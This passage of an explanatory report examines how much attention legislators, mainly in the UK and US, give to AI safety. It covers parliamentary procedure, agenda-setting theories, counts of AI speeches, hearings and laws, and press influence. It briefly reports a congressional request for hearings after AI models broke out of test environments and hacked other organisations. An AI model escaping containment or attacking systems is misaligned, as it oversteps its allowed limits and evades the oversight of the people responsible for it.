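# Legislators' attention to AI safety and what raises it

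## How an issue reaches a legislature's agenda

AI safety is the prevention of serious harm from advanced AI systems, including harm from misuse, accidents and loss of control (when people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system). It is one part of AI policy, a much wider field that also covers copyright, jobs, data protection and the siting of data centres. A debate on AI in schools, for example, is about AI policy but usually has little to do with AI safety. Measuring legislators' attention to the gravest risks therefore requires counting AI safety separately, because a parliament can discuss AI every week and rarely discuss those risks.

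Legislators in national, devolved and state legislatures have limited sitting hours, committee slots and staff time, and AI safety competes for these with every other subject. A legislature's agenda is the set of subjects it is giving time to at a given moment, and a new subject usually gets onto it at the expense of an old one.

### Who controls the time

In the UK House of Commons, the government, "broadly speaking", determines the timing of business, according to the House's guide to procedure (House of Commons, 2017). Under the standing order *Arrangement of public business* (UK Parliament, 2022), government business has precedence at every sitting, with some exceptions. Opposition parties get twenty days a session, seventeen of them for the Leader of the Opposition. Backbenchers, the MPs who hold no ministerial or opposition front-bench post, get thirty-five days, up to eight of which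 can take place outside the main Chamber. Private members' bills, which MPs outside the government bring in, have precedence on thirteen Fridays. Together these make 68 days in a session that typically has about 150.

By 2007, the Prime Minister and both major opposition parties had already voiced concern about government dominance of parliament. That year the Constitution Unit's *The House Rules?*, the product of a two-year research project, proposed ways to give backbenchers and committees more control, drawing on ideas from Scotland, Germany, New Zealand and Australia. Because the government's business takes precedence, most ways for a backbencher to get a law on AI safety today involve going through a minister.

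An MP can more easily get a debate, by asking the Backbench Business Committee, a group of MPs that allocates the thirty-five days of backbench time. These debates seldom end in a vote on a particular action. According to the UK Parliament's *Backbench Business debates*, they are meant to raise awareness, influence policy and put views on record. Many different subjects compete for the time. The committee's *List of subjects debated during backbench time in the 2022-23 session* (2023) shows that debates in one week of October 2023 covered subjects including the menopause, IVF provision and the UN Sustainable Development Goals. By then backbenchers had used 67.5 days in an unusually long session, 25 of them in Westminster Hall.

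A backbencher from any party can raise an issue in Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber of the Commons, and a minister has to respond. MPs cannot vote on any action there, according to the UK Parliament's *Westminster Hall debates*. For most Tuesday and Wednesday slots, MPs enter a ballot run by the Speaker's Office. The Petitions Committee can fill up to three hours on a Monday, which gives campaigners outside parliament a way to get an issue debated, according to the same source. These debates have no legal power, but the Electoral Reform Society's *What is a Westminster Hall debate?* says they establish where MPs stand and allow detailed discussion when the main Chamber has no time. Every sitting day also ends with a half-hour adjournment debate, where a minister replies and there is no vote, according to the UK Parliament's *Adjournment debates*.

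In evidence published by the House of Commons, Dr Louise Thompson said that squeezing debates into Thursdays lowers attendance in both Westminster Hall and the Chamber, which she called a "Thursday problem". A ninety-minute debate on AI safety can reach very few MPs.

Questions take less of everyone's time. An oral question brings a minister to answer in person and allows a follow-up, but many more MPs want to ask one than question time can hold (UK Parliament, *Parliamentary questions*). One MP told the Procedure Committee (2026) that his applications failed about 95% of the time. He valued written questions as a quicker way to get a ministerial answer on the record, and as preparation for debates on technical subjects. According to the UK Parliament's *Written answers*, ministers by convention answer an ordinary written question within seven days. An MP can also name the day for the answer,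 with at least two days' notice and for no more than five questions a day.

Written questions take little effort to ask, so their number can rise even when MPs have no new concerns. In late 2025 MPs asked more than 600 per sitting day, over twice the usual number in earlier years, according to the Hansard Society's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026). The causes it lists include AI tools, which let MPs and their staff draft questions faster, and a small group of unusually active members. It cites a Sky News analysis in which ten MPs accounted for 20% of the questions in the second half of 2025. Even if questions about AI doubled over those years, their share of all questions might not have risen.

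Select committees, which are cross-party groups of MPs, can examine an issue in more depth. They choose their own inquiries, call witnesses and publish reports, to which the government normally replies. A member who wants an inquiry has to persuade colleagues to spend weeks on the subject, so an inquiry is a stronger sign of interest than a single question. Committees can also present their work to the Chamber in short statements, which had become more popular by April 2026, according to a Commons speech reproduced by Westminster Brief.

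A private member's bill is the only instrument on this list that can itself become law, but it is also the hardest to use. A ballot early in the session decides who gets priority. From the eighth of the thirteen Fridays set aside for these bills, those at a late stage go ahead of those still waiting for their second reading, the first debate on principle, so a bill that starts slowly can run out of time.

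In the US Congress, committee chairs decide most of what their committees hear, and the majority's leaders largely control which bills reach the floor. Members of the minority party can question witnesses at a hearing but can rarely get a hearing scheduled. Giving a speech is easier. House members can speak briefly on subjects they choose, and senators have more latitude. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) opens with a July 2003 speech in which Senator James Inhofe argued for about two hours that catastrophic global warming was a hoax. Several committees can also claim the same subject. In earlier work, Jones and Baumgartner found that such overlaps broke up monopolies on information and increased its supply, which should help a subject like AI that falls to no single committee.

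### Four theories of how subjects rise

Political scientists' research on why some problems reach the agenda began long before anyone asked the question about AI. Four of their theories come up often, and their predictions differ.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams that run largely independently of each other. The first is problems that people want government to deal with. The second is policy proposals, which specialists revise for years, often without a particular crisis in mind. The third is politics, including elections, changes of government and the public mood. An issue has its best chance of reaching the agenda when the three streams meet and a "policy window" opens. Joining them before the window closes usually takes a policy entrepreneur, someone willing to invest time and reputation in a proposal. Bad statistics are often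 not enough to start this process. Problems need "a little push", in Kingdon's words, from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience.

Applied to AI safety, the theory predicts that alarm will fade without a workable proposal, and that a well-drafted bill will fail in a year when ministers do not want one. It also predicts that the same briefing will achieve little in one session and a good deal in another. This makes the theory difficult to refute, since an advocate can explain any failure by saying that the window was closed.

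Kingdon's model is also weak at explaining long periods without change, a problem that Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) discusses. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in 1993 that these periods occur when a small set of interest groups, committees and agencies holds a "policy monopoly", controlling both how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. Change comes when the losing side appeals to a wider audience and the prevailing image of the policy changes. Their example is nuclear power, which Americans associated with progress in the 1950s but had begun to connect with environmental danger and weapons proliferation by the 1960s, although specialists had known of such concerns for years.

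Jones and Baumgartner later made limited attention central to the theory. They argue that policymakers have more information than they can sort, so they ignore a signal for years while errors accumulate, then overcorrect. Policy therefore stays stable for long periods and then changes suddenly, a pattern the two call punctuated equilibrium. No fixed level of severity triggers a government response, because a warning that would have led to action when the agenda was quiet can fail when it is crowded. How the groups behind the warning are organised also matters, as does emotion, which governs where attention goes.

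If this theory is right, legislators already receive more research than they can read, and getting them to notice another digest on AI risk is harder than producing it. Their attention to AI safety should stay low for long stretches and then jump, perhaps when people who have thought of AI as a source of growth begin to see it as a source of danger. The theory still allows for patient persuasion, because information can overcome institutional resistance if it is intense enough or if political actors keep reinterpreting it. But the evidence is American, and the theory's proponents suspect that hierarchical systems produce less information than pluralist ones. The theory may therefore not fit the House of Commons, where the government controls the timetable.

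Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about what happens after a jump. American public attention, wrote Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, rarely stays on one domestic issue for long, even when the issue is important and unresolved. He divided the "issue-attention cycle" into five stages:

1. The problem exists and may alarm experts, but the public takes little notice.
2. Dramatic events bring alarm, together with confidence that a solution is near.
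3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines through discouragement, denial or boredom, often while a newer issue is arriving.
5. The problem drops into a long period of lesser attention with occasional revivals.

The last stage differs from the first because new institutions and programmes usually survive the loss of interest. Downs also expected problems that had been through the cycle to receive more attention on average than those that had not.

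Downs gave three traits of problems that tend to go through the issue-attention cycle. Only a minority suffers from them, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from the arrangements that cause them, and they are not exciting, or are no longer so. AI safety has the second trait, since many people use AI products and the makers earn a lot of money from them. It also has the first, as long as the worst harms have not yet happened. The third is doubtful because new AI systems keep making news, which by Downs's account could delay the decline in public attention. Downs wrote about the public, so applying his argument to legislators requires a link between public concern and their attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) provides part of that link, finding that government organisations were most active during or just after the period of greatest public concern. Gupta (2015)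 reviews the studies that tested Downs's propositions.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Thomas Birkland studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events changed the dominant issues on the agenda of their policy field. They could also mobilise interest groups, some of which worked to expand the issue and others to contain it. The effect depended on the type of event and on who was already active in the field.

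Birkland (2018) later argued that Kingdon had defined a focusing event too broadly, and considered limiting the term to an unpredictable event that "bowls over everything on the agenda". *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* also cautions that even a sudden and harmful event may fail to focus anyone's attention. This suggests that a visible AI accident will draw more legislative attention than harm that builds up gradually, provided that organised groups are ready to explain what the accident means. Developers will probably offer a narrower explanation.

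The theories are easiest to tell apart by what they predict for the months after a surge in attention. Downs would expect interest to fade but some institutions created during the surge to remain. Baumgartner and Jones allow for a lasting change if the image of AI has shifted and new committees or agencies have taken up the subject. Birkland would expect the outcome to depend largely on which groups the event mobilised. A record of speeches that stops a month after an incident is too short to show which of these outcomes occurred.

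### From attention to law

Campaigners and researchers often speak of "progress" with legislators when they mean quite different things.

| Outcome | What it means | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Time or words that legislators give to a subject in speeches, questions, debates and hearings, whatever position they take | Official records |
| Engagement | An act by a single legislator or office, such as opening a briefing, attending a meeting, asking a question or signing a statement | Email logs, attendance lists, signatures |
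| Stated position | A public view on what should happen | Speeches, votes, signed statements |
| Enacted law | A measure that has passed every required stage and has legal force | The statute book |

The categories overlap. A written question is both engagement and a small amount of attention, and a signature on a statement also records a position. But success in one category does not guarantee success in the next. Inhofe's two hours would add to any count of Senate attention to climate change, though he was arguing against action. An MP may attend three briefings and remain undecided, and every speaker in a Westminster Hall debate can favour regulation without the law changing.

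Requirements for supermajorities within institutions and for agreement among several institutions make it harder to turn a majority's stated position into a statute, an effect Jones and Baumgartner call "drag". AI legislation can also pass with little attention, because a government with a majority can include a clause on AI in a large bill and pass it after very little debate.

### What each kind of evidence can show

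The evidence on what raises attention differs in how much it can establish about cause. From weakest to strongest, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Counts of speeches, questions or hearings show how much attention a subject gets. They give no reason for it, and they mislead when the total volume of activity is changing, so a subject's share is usually more informative than its raw number.
2. Case reports, including campaigners' accounts of their own work, can trace a plausible path from a meeting to a question or a signature. They seldom establish the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the meeting, and a campaign has good reason to publish its successes.
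3. Time series show whether attention rose before or after an event. A sharp rise within days of an accident is decent evidence, especially if comparable subjects stayed flat. Over longer periods, press coverage, new products and elections all move together and become hard to separate.
4. Randomised trials give the best evidence of cause. In a field experiment, researchers assign real legislators or offices by chance to receive, say, a briefing, and compare them with those who did not. With enough participants, a clear difference is unlikely to come from anything else.

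A trial's result applies only to the outcome the researchers measured. A trial that measures whether offices open an email tests engagement, and a large effect on engagement is not firm evidence of an effect on speeches or votes. Trials also work best for inexpensive interventions that researchers can deliver in large numbers. Researchers cannot randomly assign major accidents to parliaments, so the main evidence on focusing events comes from time series.

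## How much parliamentary time AI and AI safety receive

In early 2026, fewer than 2% of speeches in 33 national parliaments touched on AI. AI safety accounts for only part of that share, and nobody seems to have published a figure for how much.

### AI's share of speeches

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) studies how political parties talk about AI and work. It covers 1,514,950 speeches from January 2023 to April 2026, excluding procedural remarks and anything the chair said, in parliaments including those of the UK, the US, Germany, Japan, India, Kenya and Brazil. Chueri and Törnberg included a parliament if they could recover its official records speech by speech, so the sample is wide but not random.

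To find the relevant speeches, they first searched in each language for terms to do with AI, automation and related algorithmic technologies. They kept the list of terms broad because they could discard irrelevant speeches later but could not recover ones the search had missed. The search returned 19,411 speeches. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then classified each speech by whether it connected the technology to work, for example to jobs, wages, skills or the monitoring of staff. Of the 5,317 speeches that did, 3,076 made the connection explicitly and the rest made it more loosely, for instance through productivity.

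The model and a human coder agreed on whether a speech was about work in 97.8% of 538 speeches. In a second set of 190 speeches, which the researchers had filled with difficult cases, the model agreed with another coder in 85.8%.

| | 2023 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches with an AI or automation term, as a share of all speeches | 1.06% | 1.70% |
| Share of those speeches linked to work | 18.0% | 33.8% |
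| AI and work, as a share of all speeches | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| AI and anything else, as a share of all speeches | 0.87% | 1.13% |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two. In 2023, 18.0% of 1.06% is about 0.19%, or roughly one speech in 520. In 2026, 33.8% of 1.70% is about 0.57%, or roughly one in 175. Work was a prominent theme in speeches about AI, accounting for about a third of them by 2026. Speeches about AI and work tripled as a share of all parliamentary speeches in three years, but they were still rare.

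About 60% of the growth in AI speeches came from speeches about work. AI speeches on other subjects grew much more slowly, from 0.87% to 1.13% of all speeches. This second group must include most speeches on AI safety, along with those on AI in health care, defence, elections and many other areas. Speeches about work can also mention loss of control, so AI safety's share could in principle exceed 1.13%, but it was very likely below 1% in these parliaments.

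The real figures for AI are probably lower than those in the first row, which counts everything the broad search found, including speeches about automation that had little to do with AI. A long speech with one passing reference to AI also counts as much as a speech entirely about it. The 2026 figure covers only four months, so a few large debates could noticeably change it.

The study also leaves out written questions, committee hearings and the House of Lords, because it covers mainly plenary debate in lower houses. The omission of the Lords matters for AI safety in the UK because peers held several of the early 2026 exchanges on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

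A member's party made little difference to how often they spoke about AI and work, but a large difference to what they said. Among speeches with a clear view of what AI means for workers, about nine in ten from the radical left described a threat, compared with around a third from liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical right parties. Members of governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition members to present AI as an opportunity. A count of speeches about AI therefore includes both enthusiasm and concern. Enthusiasm was more common in this case, as 55.2% of the responses speakers proposed were about enabling AI and investing in it, and 21.8% were about regulating or restricting it.

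Even the calls for regulation were mostly about subjects other than safety. The largest group, at 36.1%, concerned copyright and protection for the creative industries and the media. The smallest, at 13.0%, covered human oversight and the management of workers by algorithm. These figures describe only the speeches about work, where one would expect little discussion of catastrophic risk, but they do show that a legislator who wants AI regulated may have no interest in AI safety.

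### Mentions in 75 countries and territories

A better-known set of figures comes from the yearly AI Index, published by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), mentions of AI in legislative proceedings rose 21.3%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. The 2024 total was more than nine times that of 2016. The figures cover 73 countries plus Hong Kong and Macao.

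The researchers searched official records for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the local language and counted each legislative session that contained it once. Calling these counts "mentions" is misleading, because a day on which one member used the phrase in passing counts the same as a day on which the whole chamber debated AI. The figure therefore does not measure how much time AI takes up within a session. It also stops rising once AI comes up in every session, even if discussion keeps growing.

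Comparisons between countries are even weaker. In 2024 Spain had the most mentions with 314, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123, while 18 of the 75 places had none. Spain's lead may partly reflect how many sessions its parliament holds and publishes. The researchers also used different kinds of records for different countries. For China they could search only the premier's annual report on the work of the government, while for Belgium they list the parliament of the Brussels region as their source, and for Czechia the Senate. A low count can therefore mean that legislators said little about AI or that the researchers had few records to search.

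The figures also lack a total to compare them against, so a rise in AI questions may only reflect a rise in questions overall. UK MPs and peers asked 49,125 written questions in 2024 and 90,331 in 2025, according to Sky News' *Number of written questions to government departments doubles in a year*. If exactly 1% had been about AI in both years, the number of AI questions would have risen by 84%, from about 491 to about 903, even though AI's share of questions had not changed.

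Raw counts of parliamentary questions can also understate MPs' interest in AI. *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (The Spectator, 2026) reports that Parliament has brought in an AI tool to deal with MPs who rely too heavily on AI for their questions. If the tool works, the number of questions about AI could fall along with all the others, even if MPs are still just as interested in the subject.

The mentions series appears to have ended. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has no section on mentions in legislative proceedings, so there is no 2025 figure to compare with the 1,889. The new edition measures attention in the US Congress by counting witnesses.

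### Witnesses at congressional hearings

Five witnesses appeared at AI-related hearings in Congress in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Stanford HAI correctly describes this as twentyfold growth since 2017, but nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when the number rose about sevenfold. By 2025 it had fallen 22% from the 2023 figure.

Members usually question each witness, so a witness count is a reasonable sign of how much committee time a subject gets. The count is approximate, though, because five witnesses may sit on one two-hour panel or appear at five separate hearings. The figures also leave out the total number of witnesses on all subjects, so they cannot show whether AI took a larger share of hearing time or Congress held more hearings overall.

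The mix of witnesses has changed as well. Stanford HAI gives the shares for each two-year Congress:

| Witnesses from | 2017–18 | 2019–20 | 2021–22 | 2023–24 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 13% | 19% | 28% | 27% | 37% |
| Academia | 26% | 35% | 19% | 25% | 15% |
| Government | 35% | 17% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Other, including civil society and nonprofits | 26% | 30% | 28% | 33% | 38% |

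Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group of witnesses, although the share for "other" is one percentage point higher. Of the 102 witnesses in 2025, about 38 came from industry and 39 from the "other" category. Industry is the largest group only if "other" is considered a mixture rather than a single group. The early percentages are also based on few witnesses, with just five in 2017.

The change is still substantial. Officials and academics together made up 61% of witnesses in the first of these Congresses and 25% in 2025. Members now hear about AI largely from companies and outside organisations, many of which want something from Congress. These shares don't measure how much witnesses said about safety, because a chief executive may spend an hour on catastrophic risk and a professor may talk only about research funding.

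The breakdown by subject does not settle that either, because Stanford HAI sorts the witnesses into twelve subject areas and none of them is AI safety. Between 2017 and 2025 the largest were general AI governance, with 113 witnesses, and national security and defence, with 74. A hearing on loss of control could fall under either heading. The House heard more witnesses than the Senate in most areas, and the difference was largest in finance and economic policy, where the House heard 36 and the Senate three.

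These figures exclude requests for hearings. For example, the Office of Rep. Casar wrote to the House Speaker to ask for hearings after AI models broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. That request would add to a witness count only if a committee agreed to hold a hearing.

### Bills and laws

Counts of legislation are easier to obtain than counts of speech, and people sometimes use them as a substitute. Members of Congress introduced 171 AI-related bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024, according to the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index, and Congress passed four in 2024. The number of bills introduced is some evidence of members' interest, since introducing a bill takes effort but needs no majority, while the number passed depends on much besides attention.

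State legislatures passed far more. The 2026 edition counts 150 AI-related state laws in 2025, 20 of them in California, compared with fewer than ten across all states in 2020. The previous edition counts 131 for 2024, but it also includes laws that lacked the phrase "artificial intelligence" but appeared on another organisation's list. The 2026 edition counts only laws with that phrase in their final text, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

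Among the G20 countries, the United States passed 25 AI-related laws at national level between 2016 and 2025, and South Korea passed 17. Stanford HAI warns that a large bill with several AI provisions counts once, and that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. California's SB 53 requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. It is among the clearest examples of AI safety legislation anywhere, but it counts the same as a law on chatbots in the state's total of 20 AI-related laws for 2025.

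Stanford HAI's 2025 edition also finds that countries whose legislatures mention AI more often tend to pass more AI laws, with exceptions such as Belgium, Portugal and Russia. This is weak evidence that discussion leads to law, because a busy parliament with good online records will tend to show many mentions and many laws whatever its members think about AI.

### Looking for AI safety in the records

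There appears to be no published series that isolates AI safety in UK parliamentary questions, Hansard (the official record of debates) or the Congressional Record. It is less clear whether one exists for European Parliament questions. The closest US source is *What Washington Says About AGI*, which used a language model to rate the views of individual members of Congress but did not measure how much time they gave to the subject.

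How much discussion of AI safety a Hansard search finds depends heavily on the search terms, such as "AI safety" or "superintelligence", and on where one searches. Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes UK parliamentary records, has at least seven entries from December 2025 to February 2026 that clearly concern AI safety. The table shows what a search of their headings would find.

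| Entry on Parallel Parliament | Subject | "Superintelligence" in heading? | "AI safety" in heading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written question, 3 December 2025 | Risks of superintelligent AI, under the heading "Artificial Intelligence" | No | No |
| Westminster Hall debate, 10 December 2025 | AI safety | No | Yes |
| Lords debate, 8 January 2026 | Keeping advanced AI safe and controllable | No | No |
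| Lords oral question, 26 January 2026 | Superintelligent AI | No | No |
| Lords short debate, 29 January 2026 | An international moratorium on superintelligent AI | No | No |
| Lords oral question, 3 February 2026 | When AI superintelligence will arrive and what it will do to the UK | Yes | No |
| Written question, 25 February 2026 | Loss of control in the National Risk Register, under the heading "Artificial Intelligence: National Security" | No | No |

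Each search finds one entry, and together they miss five of the seven. These examples are not a random sample, so five in seven may not be the usual error rate. But a researcher who relied on headings could easily have concluded that Parliament barely discussed the subject that winter.

Some of the misses are easy to fix. Searching for the stem "superintelligen" picks up both "superintelligence" and "superintelligent". Searching the full text instead of the headings would find the debate of 8 January, which Lord Fairfax opened by calling the advent of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", as Parallel Parliament records. The question of 25 February is harder to find. Iqbal Mohamed MP asked whether the government would include "AI loss-of-control scenarios" in its register of national risks, and a search for either of the two usual terms could miss it.

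Official vocabulary also changes. In May 2024 the UK government's body for testing AI models was called the AI Safety Institute. By December 2025 it was the AI Security Institute, and ministers used that name in answering two of the questions in the table. A search for "AI safety" finds the old name but not the new one, so the number of hits could fall even if ministers talked about the same risks as before.

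A wider search, such as "AI" together with "safe", would return speeches about self-driving cars, online abuse and medical devices, most of which have little to do with serious harm from advanced systems. DSIT, the UK government's technology department, says keyword searches can also overlook relevant content, and gives this as one reason for Parlex, its tool for searching parliamentary records by meaning.

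The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* describes an attempt to measure talk of AI in UK Parliament speeches from 2015 to 2022. The researchers expected to need only a few lines of code, but the work took about half a year. They had to decide how to filter and sample the speeches, where to set cut-offs and which common words to ignore, and they could not tell in advance which techniques would prove useless. Another team could make different, defensible choices and get a different trend.

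The title of a US hearing also may not show that AI safety came up. In June 2025 a House committee held a hearing called "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", a title that does not suggest AI safety. At the hearing, Representative Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and described the film's rogue machines as a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He then immediately warned that China was trying to dominate AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025).

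Such a passage is hard to classify because it describes machines escaping human control, which is a safety concern, but uses that to argue for beating a rival. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi judged that most of the talk at the hearing was about American leadership, although some members asked excellent questions. Counting the whole hearing as AI safety would exaggerate the attention safety received, but leaving it out would miss those questions.

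Classifying individual statements instead of whole hearings would let a researcher separate a minute on loss of control from an hour on copyright. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 for industry influence. All six were titled "Oversight of AI", but one was about the future of journalism and another about election deepfakes. The paper sorts individual statements, mostly about three lines long, by theme, though it does so to identify shared ideas and not to measure time.

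### What a usable series would need

A series on AI safety would first need a written definition and rulings on borderline cases. For example, deepfake fraud is misuse of AI, but most of it falls short of the serious harm that AI safety covers. A chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm is serious harm, but some researchers would classify it as a child protection issue. Two counts that treated such cases differently could not be compared, even if they covered the same parliament.

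The two-step method that Chueri and Törnberg used for speeches about work would also suit AI safety. Researchers would first search broadly for every speech that might be relevant, including terms such as "loss of control", "frontier AI" and "existential risk", and then have a language model or trained coders sort the results. They would also need to read a random sample of the speeches that the search did not return, to estimate how many relevant ones it had missed.

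ONS Data Science Campus' *ParliAI* monitors what members of the UK's legislatures say about the Office for National Statistics. Each day it collects new contributions, keeps those that contain the office's name or initials, and passes them to a language model that picks out the relevant passages. It splits very long contributions into overlapping pieces so that the model has the surrounding context. Finding relevant contributions by name is easy for an office with a fixed name, but it would be much harder for AI safety because legislators have no single name for the subject.

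Sorting speeches by subject also becomes less reliable as the subject becomes rarer. Chueri and Törnberg's test results imply that their model wrongly labelled about five of 377 speeches as about work, an error rate of 1.3%. If a model for AI safety performed equally well on 1,000 AI speeches, 50 of them about safety, it would find about 48 of the 50 and wrongly add about 13 others. About one in five of the speeches it labelled as safety would then be false matches. If only ten of the 1,000 were about safety, it would still add about 13 false matches, and they would outnumber the correct ones. People would have to check the results by hand, which is feasible when there are only a few dozen.

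Each figure would need a denominator. For debates, this is the total number of speeches or, better, words; for written questions, all written questions that year; and for hearings, all witnesses or hours of testimony. Adding these measures into one index would be a mistake because they respond to different things. Legislators can ask almost unlimited written questions, while the number of oral questions depends mainly on how many slots there are.

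The numbers for a single parliament would be small. Chueri and Törnberg's 19,411 speeches, from 33 parliaments over 40 months, average about 15 a month per parliament. If one in twenty concerned AI safety, the average parliament would have fewer than ten a year, and one debate with a dozen speakers would more than double that year's total. A series would therefore need to count separate debates and separate legislators as well as speeches, so that readers could distinguish a single well-attended debate from a lasting change across the chamber.

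## Whether press coverage and public concern lead legislators

AI comes up more often in newspapers than in legislatures. In 2025, 7.70% of *Wall Street Journal* articles contained both a term for AI and a word for risk, while fewer than 2% of parliamentary speeches mentioned AI at all. This is unsurprising, since a business newspaper covers technology companies every day. But if press coverage or public concern influences what legislators discuss, campaigners could raise attention to AI safety without meeting legislators. That depends on how much of the coverage concerns safety, and on whether legislators follow the press and the public or lead them.

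### How much of the coverage concerns AI safety

The *Journal* figure comes from *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026), which searched 387,051 articles from 2016 to 2025. It found 7,787 articles, about 2%, that contained at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 words and word forms for risk or uncertainty, such as "danger", "fear" and "crisis". Their share rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, most sharply after 2022.

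This filter lets in many articles unrelated to AI risk, such as one on a chipmaker that also mentions the danger of a recession. Shen therefore used software to sort the articles into 18 topics, read the 20 most typical articles in each, and counted those that seriously discussed a harm from AI. Shen dropped four topics that had three or fewer such articles. A topic needed only five to stay, so most of the articles in the remaining 14 may be about something else, and the 7.70% is best read as an upper limit.

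Shen then compared the wording of the 14 topics with the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from 74 existing frameworks. The category closest to AI safety, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", received zero weight in every topic. The *Journal* did cover the subject, and Shen quotes one headline about a "Godfather of AI" who fears human extinction. But the method gives a category no weight when others match a topic's vocabulary better, so it can miss a subject that appears regularly inside larger stories. It also matches some stories to unexpected categories. For example, the peaks in the "misinformation" series came mainly from news about AI policy, including technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen's result suggests that AI safety was not a distinct recurring theme in one business newspaper, but it cannot show how many articles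 discussed it.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected a more general news sample of 31,252 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Using GPT-4o, they identified negative impacts of AI in 12,385 of the articles, or about 40%, and sorted these impacts into the same seven MIT categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

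Among US articles that covered negative impacts of AI, 37.3% discussed socioeconomic and environmental harm, 31.1% malicious use, 20.2% discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0% safety, failures and limitations. Only Israel had a higher share for safety, at 21.4%. If 40% of US articles on AI covered negative impacts, as in the full sample, about 8% discussed safety, failures and limitations.

Even 8% overstates the share for loss of control, because the category also includes chatbots with weak guardrails and systems that work badly. Left-leaning US outlets wrote mostly about these problems, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities, including extinction and the loss of control over civilisation. Serious misuse also counts as AI safety, but much of the misuse that Allaham and colleagues quote is political. Right-leaning outlets worried about government making AI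 "woke", and left-leaning outlets worried about AI spreading far-right content. Very few articles in left-leaning outlets mentioned AI advising terrorists on biological weapons.

The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, because the rest were behind paywalls or no longer online. The sample is therefore weak evidence about subscription newspapers, which many legislators and their staff probably read.

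Newspapers covered the fear of losing control of AI well before ChatGPT. According to the literature review in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Fast and Horvitz found this fear growing over 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, alongside hopes for AI in health care.

The people who raised long-term AI risk in Swedish newspapers were mostly academics. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched the papers' debate and opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 articles containing an AI term, but only 74 were about AI. Three researchers read these 74 and judged whether risk was part of the main argument. In 32 articles it was not, 31 concerned short-term risks such as biased facial recognition, and 11 concerned long-term risks, meaning hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence.

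Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 articles and NGOs wrote ten, but neither group wrote any of the 11 on long-term risk. Academics wrote eight of those, and people from industry, alone or with academics, wrote the other three. One mathematician wrote four. In such a small debate, one persistent professor can write a good part of the national coverage. The study period ends less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so the findings describe an early stage of the debate.

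### How researchers test who leads

Researchers who want to know whether the press or the public leads legislators usually count how often each group mentions a subject, week by week, and look for a pattern in the order. The standard tool is a vector autoregression. It predicts each group's activity from its own recent past and the recent past of every other group. For Congress, the public and a newspaper, with two weeks of history, the equation for Congress is:

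C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + p₁P(t−1) + p₂P(t−2) + n₁N(t−1) + n₂N(t−2) + error

C(t) is the number of messages from Congress this week, C(t−1) is the number last week, and P and N are the same counts for the public and the newspaper. The computer picks the values of a, b, p and n that best fit the record. The equation includes Congress's own past because a busy week tends to follow a busy week whatever anyone else does. If p₁ and p₂ are close to zero, knowing how much the public posted recently does not improve the prediction. If they are clearly different from zero, the public's activity precedes that of Congress. Two more equations, for the public and the newspaper, test the opposite directions at the same time.

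Public discussion of AI can precede legislators' discussion without causing it. If a company releases a striking new model on a Friday, for example, users may post about it that evening, while members of Congress wait for their staff to draft something and post the following week. The public would come first in the data even if no member had read any of those posts. People may also discuss a hearing on AI the week before it takes place, in which case the hearing caused the discussion.

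*The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation* (Sheshadri, Hang and colleagues, 2018) applied a related method, the Granger causality test, to other policy subjects. It found that the volume of news on a subject predicted both public interest, measured by yearly Google searches, and US federal legislation. Despite the paper's title, the test can show only that the news came first. Yearly data make the evidence weaker still, because many other things can happen within a year.

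### The public, the press and Congress

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) is the most detailed test of whether press coverage and public concern lead legislators on AI. It uses 4,895,518 public posts on Twitter with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles containing "artificial intelligence", all from January 2017 to December 2019.

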